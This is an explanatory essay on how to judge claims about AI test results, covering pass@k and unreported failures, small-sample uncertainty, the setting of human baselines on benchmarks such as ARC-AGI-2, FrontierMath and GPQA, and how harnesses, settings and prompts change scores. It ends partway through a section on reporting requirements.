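People can select successes as easily as failures, usually by trying many times and publishing what worked. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try. Its chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of tries. A model with only a 1% chance per try has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a 95% chance in 300. A reader who sees only the solution can't tell these models from one that succeeds every time.

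A correct proof is just as correct whether it took one try or 300. If software can easily reject the failures, the extra tries only add computing time. The number of tries matters much more when an expert has to read 20 answers to find the good one, or when the reader wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that this removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried, which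 eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called "the missing number". Solving ten of 12 problems would be a very different result from solving ten of 500. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's contributions to research mathematics up to July 2026 as "an existence proof", and that description seems to fit the August announcement too.

### The Erdős problems

A test with a known number of problems followed a month later. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open, and Bloom picked 68 of them that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the resulting benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where they quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about the earlier evidence: "Successes are announced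 and failures are not."

Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI let each of five models try each of the 68 conjectures once, and ended a try when it had cost $300 or run for 72 hours. The models had no internet access or human help, and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

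Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once across all attempts, and states repeatedly that this is not a benchmark score.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
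| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On these five problems, Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, or 70%. But the table leaves out another 56 problems, on which Epoch AI completed 172 attempts with no successes. Including those lowers the rate to 14 in 192, or about 7%. So an announcement that covered only the solved problems could have been accurate and still made the success rate look about ten times as high.

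In the repeats, Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so luck probably played little part. Its successes on problems 548 and 571 look more like the 10% example, though three attempts are too few to tell. Three failures on a single problem are weak evidence that Astra can't solve it. If it had a 10% chance per attempt on one of the 56, it would still fail all three attempts 73% of the time. But it can't have had a 10% chance on all of them. With no successes in 172 attempts, its average chance per attempt was probably below 2%.

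Problem 1 shows why a budget fixed in advance matters. Astra disproved this 1931 problem during the benchmark run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the model's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the true prices the disproof cost $405, which was over the budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. Counting it would have made the result 3 of 68. The correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work by an incorrect budget display.

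The cost per solved problem also depends on which attempts one counts. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems.

Even this set was mildly filtered, because Bloom could choose only problems that were still open, and people had already been trying AI models on his website's problems for more than a year. The 3% therefore applies to problems that were still unsolved after earlier efforts. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of similar quality before August 2026. Including those would raise the score to between about 7% (5 of 71) and 10% (7 of 73), though this comparison is loose because the earlier solutions came from other systems after an unknown number of attempts.

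By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Bloom had fixed his list beforehand, so even these outside successes can be counted out of 68. But the solvers had no common budget and the number of attempts is unknown, so 17 of 68 is not comparable with Astra's 2 of 68.

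### Small sets of questions

Chance also affects scores when nobody has selected anything, and the effect is large on the short lists of questions that newspapers and experts tend to use. If a model has a true success rate r, its score on n randomly drawn questions typically varies by about √(r(1 − r)/n). The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, contains every r that lies within 1.96 of these units of the observed score. Solving for r gives the limits

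(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where s is the observed score and z is 1.96. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right, the intervals are:

| Right answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 18 of 30 | 42% to 75% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

A score of six out of ten could therefore come from a model that usually fails or from one that gets more than four in five questions right. Detecting small differences between models takes far more questions. Bowman and Dahl estimate a few thousand for an improvement from 80% to 81%.

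Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, and the other models solved none. The intervals for these scores, about 1% to 10% and about 0% to 5%, overlap. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and differed on exactly two problems, Astra would be the one to solve both a quarter of the time. The benchmark run alone is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better. Astra's repeated success on problems 74 and 126 strengthens the case, though Epoch AI did not report giving the other models the same extra attempts.

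The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum). Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight might settle all seven, although they would be surprised if it did. When questions are related like this, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

A more basic assumption behind the confidence interval is that the questions are a random sample of the kind the claim is about. In the worked example, the model gets 88 of the 320 kept questions right on a second run, which gives an interval of 23% to 33%, but its true average on the original 1,000 is 68%. Keeping more of its failures would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to 68%.

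## Setting the human score

To compare a model with experts, a tester needs a human score on the same questions. Sumner had none for his oil question. Even when people take the test, their score can vary widely depending on their working conditions and how the tester adds up their answers.

### What the tester has to decide

A human baseline takes at least seven decisions:

- who counts as an expert (a professor, a doctoral student, someone who does the work for a living)
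- whether each person answers only the questions in their own field
- how much time they get
- which books, search engines, software and colleagues they may use
- how to pay them, and whether the pay depends on right answers
- how many people answer each question
- whether to report the average person, the best person or the pooled group, which gets credit for a question if anyone in it (or some minimum number of people) got it right

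Whether specialists answer questions outside their own fields can alone reverse a result. Suppose an exam covers eight fields equally, and every specialist gets 80% of the questions right in their own field and 10% elsewhere. If specialists answer only in their own fields, they average 80%. If everyone answers everything, they average (80% + 7 × 10%) / 8, or about 19%. A model that scores 45% is well below the experts under the first rule and well above them under the second. The first rule suits a reader deciding whether to ask a specialist or the model. The second compares the model with one person taking the whole exam, which people rarely have to do.

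*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, covers most of these decisions. Under this standard, a developer with a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. The developer should also justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure it used for the model. A developer without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

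### Six human scores for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a successor to the ARC visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people with a wide range of jobs. Each person worked alone at a computer for 90 minutes and got $115 to $150 for turning up, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. A candidate puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved at least one part of it within two attempts.

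ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind ARC-AGI-2, gave two human scores when it launched the benchmark: 100% for a panel of "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average. Johnivan (2025) reported the 60% figure in eWeek. A LessWrong post, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, objected that the foundation's leaderboard listed people at 100%. Using a chart by Chollet and colleagues, the post estimated that people averaged 53% or lower on the 120 puzzles ARC Prize uses to score models. Chollet and colleagues give three more figures, for a total of six.

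| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles in the benchmark that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts on the selected puzzles, aggregated by puzzle |
| 66% | Successful attempts on the selected puzzles' test grids, all counted together |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate test grids, including those later dropped |
| 60% | The "average" in the launch table |
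| 53% or lower | The LessWrong estimate for the 120 puzzles used to score models |

The human score is 100% because ARC Prize dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people solved. This is adversarial filtering in reverse, and it still keeps some hard puzzles. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle. If each of nine people has a 30% chance of solving one, at least two will solve it with probability 1 − 0.7⁹ − 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or about 80%. On a benchmark made only of such puzzles, the human score would be 100% by the panel measure and 30% by the average.

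The averages, by contrast, are probably too low. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle usually counted as failing it. The LessWrong post points out that the pay scheme rewarded skipping. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes and 62% of attempts succeeded, so someone could expect to earn roughly $13 from ten minutes on other puzzles, but at most $5 from staying with one hard puzzle. People given a fixed list of puzzles and more time might well have had a higher average.

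Gemini Deep Think, a Google system, later scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average test-taker and 15 points below the panel. The average seems the better comparison for a claim about people in general, because the model also has to answer every puzzle by itself. The panel score mainly shows that the puzzles are solvable.

The launch table lists people at 98% on the original ARC puzzles and 100% on the new ones, which misleadingly suggests that the new ones are slightly easier. According to the LessWrong post, the 98% was the score of one person who tried all 100 of the old private puzzles. The table's average for the original, 64.2%, matches a result in *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study of the old puzzles, but that result allowed three attempts per puzzle. With two attempts, which is ARC Prize's stated rule for the table, people averaged 60.2%. In the same study, 98.8% of the puzzles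 were solved by at least one person within three attempts, so the gap between average and pooled scores already existed for the original ARC.

For ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, ARC Prize compares how many actions people and models need. It recruited members of the general public in San Francisco and, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, did not mention AI testing to them. Ten people try each game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation ranks only those who complete a level, by the number of actions they used, and takes roughly the middle person's count as the baseline. If only four or five of the ten finish, a model has to match the third-best of the ten, which is much harder than matching a typical person.

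### Teams of mathematicians on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to compete in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. The aim was to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems that range from undergraduate level to ones that even Fields Medal winners find hard. About forty people took part, some of them subject experts and others undergraduates with outstanding competition records. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of four or five had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

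The eight teams solved 19% of the problems on average, and most solved between 13% and 26%. Their combined solutions covered 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined. Epoch AI concluded that AI was not yet unambiguously superhuman on these problems.

Pooling gives people several chances at each problem. Epoch AI compares it to pass@8, which credits a model with any problem it solves at least once in eight attempts. But o4-mini had only one attempt, so giving it eight would have been a fairer comparison with the pool. Pooling helps less when the teams solve the same problems. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the pool would have solved 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81% of them. It solved only 35%, so the teams must have mostly solved the same ones.

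The average also has a weakness, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced subjects. The prize scoring may have lowered it further. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem and one for an easier one, plus an extra point for each subject in which they solved a problem. Teams competing for the $1,000 first prize therefore had reason to spend time on hard problems, but Epoch AI later compared them with the model by the share of problems solved. The model solved five of 23 problems, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 42%, a range that includes both human scores.

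Epoch AI also estimated what people would score on the whole benchmark, where only 40% of problems are research-level, compared with 70% in the competition. Reweighting by difficulty raised the team average to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%, and Epoch AI chose a human baseline of 30% to 50%. But it acknowledged that the same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, while its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. If the method inflates human scores by the same factor, the two human scores would be about 15% and 27%. The factor may differ for people, so the competition is much better evidence about its own 23 problems than about the other 277.

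### Specialists, non-specialists and GPQA

GPQA, released in 2023, has two human scores because its makers wanted questions that clever people could not simply look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour per question on average.

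Guessing on every question would give a score of about 25%. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 34%, as the outsiders did, so half an hour of searching helped them very little. By the same calculation, the specialists' score is equivalent to knowing about 53% of the answers. Their adjusted score of 74% is a fair comparison only if the model's score is adjusted in the same way.

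Most model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two specialists both got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when GPQA came out, and later models have improved substantially. The specialists' 65% is for all 448 questions, so it isn't a fair comparison for a newer model's Diamond score. On Diamond, the two specialists who checked each question scored 100% because the subset includes only questions they both got right.

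A new specialist would score between 65% and 100% on Diamond. Suppose specialists have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the full set and a 40% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two checkers would both answer an easier question correctly 81% of the time and a harder one 16% of the time, so easier questions would make up about 84% of those kept. A third specialist would then score about 82% on the kept questions. With these invented numbers, a model that scored 75% on Diamond would appear to beat the experts by 10 points if compared with their 65% average, although it would be about 7 points behind the third specialist.

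Phan and colleagues tested only models on Humanity's Last Exam, so no measurement supports a claim that humans "excel" at it. Every question had at least one author who knew the answer, so the contributors' pooled score would be close to 100%, but this is again a result of the exam's design. An individual would do far worse. Cohen did badly even in history, his own subject, and most specialists would presumably do no better outside theirs.

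### Microsoft's doctors

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI system had diagnosed difficult medical cases more than four times as accurately as experienced doctors. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported accuracy of 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 practising physicians. The cases came from a series in the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes them because they are hard and instructive.

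In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings, and another judges the diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five doctors with different jobs, such as keeping a ranked list of possible diseases or arguing against the current favourite.

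The doctors worked in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues set no time limit per case but asked the doctors to complete as many as possible during the study. The doctors spent 11.8 minutes on each case. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Together they made 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases.

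| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Most accurate physician | 41% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures are for all 304 cases, but the systems tended to do better on the 56 given to the doctors, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. King and Nori said the system was both more accurate and cheaper than the doctors. That is true of the version that scored 79.9%, but the version that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much as the doctors did.

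Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the comparison on a BMJ blog. They objected that:

- the doctors had no textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues or real-time feedback, which are normal parts of medical practice
- 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis
- the journal had picked the cases because they were atypical
- the work had not been through peer review.

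Microsoft had already defended the conditions. Nori and colleagues explained that doctors with a search engine could have found the original cases and their answers online, and that some search engines now show AI-written summaries. King and Nori said the restrictions allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". Nori and colleagues conceded that their human score was a first approximation, that generalists would normally refer such patients to specialists, and that the results might not carry over to everyday illness. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

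The complaint that there were too few doctors is the weakest of the four. The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses, and even the best of them scored below plain GPT-4o, so chance can't explain the gap between these doctors and the AI systems. The group's small size matters more for deciding which other doctors the result applies to, and even a larger group of generalists wouldn't have shown how specialists do.

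The complaint about resources is stronger, because a low score can reflect poor conditions as well as lack of ability. Taking away search from both sides hurts a generalist, who would normally look up a rare disease, much more than a language model, which still has what it learned from a great deal of medical writing. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO also ran several simulated panels of doctors in parallel and had a further panel choose the final diagnosis, while the human doctors could not consult colleagues. This difference explains little of the result, since o3 scored 78.6% without any panel. Nobody measured the effect of taking away search. Microsoft could have given the doctors offline textbooks, or let them search with the journal's cases blocked.

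The choice of cases also favoured the AI system. If the journal's editors pick cases that generalists usually get wrong, the generalists' low score is partly by design, as GPT-4o's was on HLE. King and Nori wrote that no single physician could cover the whole series. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. One doctor may well be the right comparison for a patient in a remote clinic with one doctor and few books, but the 20% is close to irrelevant for a patient whose doctor can refer them to a specialist.

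### Questions on which people agree

Other testers choose questions that suit people. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (October 2026) released 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stopped chasing a bus. People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort.

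Guo and colleagues recruited annotators through a commercial data-annotation provider, and these annotators wrote 3,466 questions. Of these, 15.1% passed three rounds of review, in which the reviewers had to be unanimous. The reviewers dropped a question if people couldn't agree on the answer, if it needed specialist knowledge, or if looking closely at the picture was enough to answer it. Twenty annotators then took the test, giving free-form answers as the models did.

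They got 94.1% of the 459 questions they were sure about right, and 85.7% of the 63 they were unsure about. That comes to 486 of 522, or 93.1%, which suggests that only one person answered each question, with each person answering about 26. If so, the 93.1% is an average rather than a pooled score, which makes it a better match for the model's score than the 100% for ARC-AGI-2. But with only one answer per question, we can't tell whether people differ much on the same question.

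The unanimity rule still makes a high human score likely. A question that one person in four sees differently would often fail one of the three reviews, so the 93.1% doesn't show how well people read pictures and videos in general. The test-takers also came from the same line of work as the question-writers, and the two groups may have shared habits about how to read a question and how much detail an answer needs. It would matter a great deal if any of the test-takers had also written or reviewed questions. Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group of annotators doesn't make an inference universal, and they treat the questions about people's thoughts and feelings as a measure of agreement with the annotators.

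None of this seems likely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points. The models answered the same 522 questions, and Guo and colleagues didn't select questions that models had failed. The result is decent evidence that ordinary people agree on many questions that GPT-6 Astra often gets wrong, but poor evidence of how common such questions are.

### A procedure for a newspaper-sized test

An editor with a few weeks and a modest budget could avoid most of these problems as follows.

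1. Decide which human the reader would otherwise ask, such as a tax adviser or a family doctor, and recruit that kind of person. Write down the choice before anyone answers.
2. Prepare 30 questions, ten in each of three fields, and find four specialists per field. Each specialist answers only the ten in their own field, which gives 120 human answers, four to each question. Nobody who wrote or chose questions takes part.
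3. Give people and model the same wording. Let the specialists use their normal reference works and search engines but not AI, and use new questions so that they can't find the answers online.
4. Allow about two hours. Pay a flat fee plus a bonus for each right answer, and keep the list fixed so that skipping a hard question never brings an easier one.
5. Run the model four times on each question, so that it also gives 120 answers.
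6. Report the average for both sides. If the article also gives the share of questions that at least one specialist got right, it should give the share that the model got right at least once in four runs.
7. Publish every specialist's score, along with how the newspaper found them and what they could use. With only 30 questions, treat a gap of a few points as a draw.
8. If the specialists can't be found or won't take part, publish the model's score without a claim about experts.

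## Choosing the AI system and its working conditions

An editor who has found the right specialists still has to decide what to compare them with. "The AI" in a headline can be any of these:

- a named model, such as Claude Opus 5.5
- a product, such as ChatGPT, whose free and paying users may get different models
- a model at a particular level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much working it does before it answers
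- a model with tools, such as web search or a way to run code
- a model in a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns

Usually it is a combination of these, and changing one part can move a score by tens of percentage points.

### The Korean entrance exam

South Korea held its national college entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), on 19 November 2026, according to VietNamNet. A day later, The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) reported how three AI tools had done on it. A reporter gave them the 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions, then checked their answers against the official key. The mathematics questions covered all three elective sections, though each student takes only one.

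| System | English (28) | Mathematics (46) | Total (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid, effort set to "High" | 28 | 46 | 74 |
| Perplexity, free | 27, with 1 blank | 44, with 1 wrong and 1 blank | 71 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32, with 2 wrong and 12 "unconfirmed" | 60 |

Each result supports some headlines and not others:

- Claude's result supports "Paid AI model gets every reading and maths question right". It doesn't support "AI gets full marks in the entrance exam", because the reporter left out English listening and all the other subjects. Even the paper's own headline, with its "all English", goes slightly too far.
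- Perplexity's result supports "Free AI tool gets 71 of 74 right". "Perplexity can't read graphs" would need more evidence than one chart and one graph in a PDF.
- ChatGPT's result supports "Free ChatGPT gets all the English right but only 70% of the maths". It doesn't support "AI still struggles with school maths", since Claude got all 46. "ChatGPT gets 30% of its maths wrong" would also be misleading. Of the 34 answers it committed to, 32 were right, or 94%.

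According to Claude, the formulas in the PDF files came through as garbled text, so it turned the pages into images and read those instead. It also used Python on two probability questions to list every possible combination and check its answers. Perplexity left its two blanks because it could not reliably recover the chart and the graph from the files. The article doesn't explain ChatGPT's 12 unconfirmed answers, but ChatGPT got everything right in English, where there were no formulas to garble, so the files may account for much of its low mathematics score. The reporter could have checked this in a few minutes by giving ChatGPT screenshots of the 12 questions. If it had then got them right, the finding would have been that free ChatGPT handles this kind of PDF badly, which matters to a student who uploads one but is not a finding about mathematics.

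The figure of "less than five minutes" was Claude's own later estimate. A model's account of its own work can be wrong, so timing the work with a stopwatch would have been better.

The Korea Times acknowledged that this was not a controlled ranking, because the timings were approximate, the settings differed and nobody had standardised the use of tools. Claude was a paid model on a high setting and ran code, while ChatGPT was a free product whose underlying model the article doesn't name. The article also doesn't say whether any of the tools could search the web, which matters because the official answers were public by the time the reporter checked the results. Perplexity left some answers blank, which suggests that it wasn't copying the answer key, but a tester should switch search off or report that it was on.

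The free version of ChatGPT is also a poor guide to what OpenAI's best model can do. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored a perfect 450 on the previous year's CSAT without internet access, according to The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026). The evaluation covered Korean, English, mathematics, Korean history and four electives. The questions and answers had been public for months, so Astra may have seen them in training. Still, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 448.5 and 448 on the same exam, so it seems unlikely that 32 out of 46 is the best OpenAI's models can do in mathematics.

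### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Even naming the exact model may not be enough. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar interactive games, with two different harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort.

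| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard (rounded) | Cost, adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

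The two scores people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six, and they come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both setups run at max effort and 45 when both run at high. Effort changes the score a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at max in the standard harness by 34 points.

ARC Prize's main argument for the standard harness is that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect the models. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The underlying worry is that an elaborate harness adds the intelligence of the people who built it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke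 University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI argued the opposite in July, before Astra came out. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex work that way. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

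The Duke result is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a weak one against settings that work for any long task. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made much the same distinction in response to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all users of a company's API (the interface through which other software uses a model). He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

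99.9% is the fairer figure for what Astra can do on these games, because any developer can switch on the same features. The conditions behind it are also closer to those of the human testers, who could remember their plans from one move to the next. 62.7% is the safer figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, though an identical interface can still handicap one model more than another if their makers trained them to work differently.

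The clearest mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done this, and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. The mistake is still easy to make, because the table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column without naming a harness. The choice of harness also matters for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100.0% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in the newsletter thezvi in November.

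Letting a model run code changes the test again. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

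The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the harness. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* for The Economist in 2022. The article quotes answers that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to absurd questions he had invented with his colleague David Bender. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. He argued that people overrate such systems because they ask easy questions whose answers are already in public text. The article doesn't give the settings, any instructions that came before the questions, or the number of questions he and Bender tried.

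*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user rictic, tested whether GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions when the prompt allowed it to. The prompt told the model to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened. Rictic used the text-davinci-002 version with default settings, flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, and published the complete output of a single attempt. With this prompt, GPT-3 reliably distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions from sensible ones.

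Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had already used this trick, according to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, adding a similar instruction and two examples to an earlier tester's prompt. His explanation was that GPT-3 continues the text as it predicts the AI in the conversation would, whether or not the result is correct. The article also points out that a good answer can prove that GPT-3 can do something, but a bad one can't prove that it can't, because a slightly different prompt may work much better.

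Rictic's critics had good arguments too. One commenter objected that the instruction gives away much of the answer by announcing that some questions will be nonsense. He guessed that the announcement raises the probability GPT-3 initially assigns to a question being nonsense from about one in 10,000 to about one in three. Raising that probability to 80% would then take evidence only eight times as likely to come from a nonsense question as from a sensible one, rather than about 40,000 times as likely. Crude clues such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing together might be enough.

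The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Some of the commenters' own tests fit this suspicion. When one of them used rictic's instruction and asked a sensible question, who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, GPT-3 replied "yo be real". When the commenter also allowed "don't know", GPT-3 gave that answer, but in a later try it replied "yo be real" again. Another commenter asked about Harding with different sampling settings and got several sets of names, apparently all wrong.

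Rictic showed that Hofstadter's examples were not good evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability to spot nonsense. But one successful run with a helpful instruction didn't show that GPT-3 understood the questions. Hofstadter was also right about the answers people got when they asked such questions without the instruction.

This no longer applies to current models. When ChatGPT came out later in 2022, a commenter on rictic's post reported that it handled the questions without any special instruction. Today's chatbots usually reject a false premise without being told to, but NPR's trial showed exceptions. The stories in that trial were plausible propaganda, which is much harder to spot than an absurd premise such as a bridge crossing Egypt.

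### Typical users and best efforts

Hofstadter and rictic were partly answering different questions. A typical-user test measures what people get from a product they are likely to use, with default settings and an ordinary prompt, while a best-effort test measures what a model can do when someone who knows it well chooses the settings, tools and prompt.

The right test depends on the decision it will inform. A parent wondering whether a child can rely on free ChatGPT for maths homework needs the typical-user result, which was 32 out of 46 with an uploaded PDF. An exam authority worried about hidden phones needs the best-effort result, because a determined cheat would use the strongest system available.

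A typical-user test and a best-effort test can give very different results and both be correct. Suppose 90% of students use a free tool that gets 70% of the questions right, and 10% use a paid one that gets them all right. The average score across students is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%, while the best-effort score is 100%. Neither score alone shows both whether the technology can do the task and whether most people will benefit from it.

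In a best-effort test, the tester should settle the prompt and harness on practice questions before using the real ones. Otherwise, the setup may fit those particular questions and fail on others, as the hand-made harness in the Duke test did. Failure after a best effort is stronger evidence of inability than failure on a first try, but someone may still find a better setup later. Testers can also help readers by saying whether the system is available to them. TNW reports that OpenAI published a score of 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitBench benchmark and later changed it to 11.5%, and that the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy.

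### What a report must state

A report of a test should give enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

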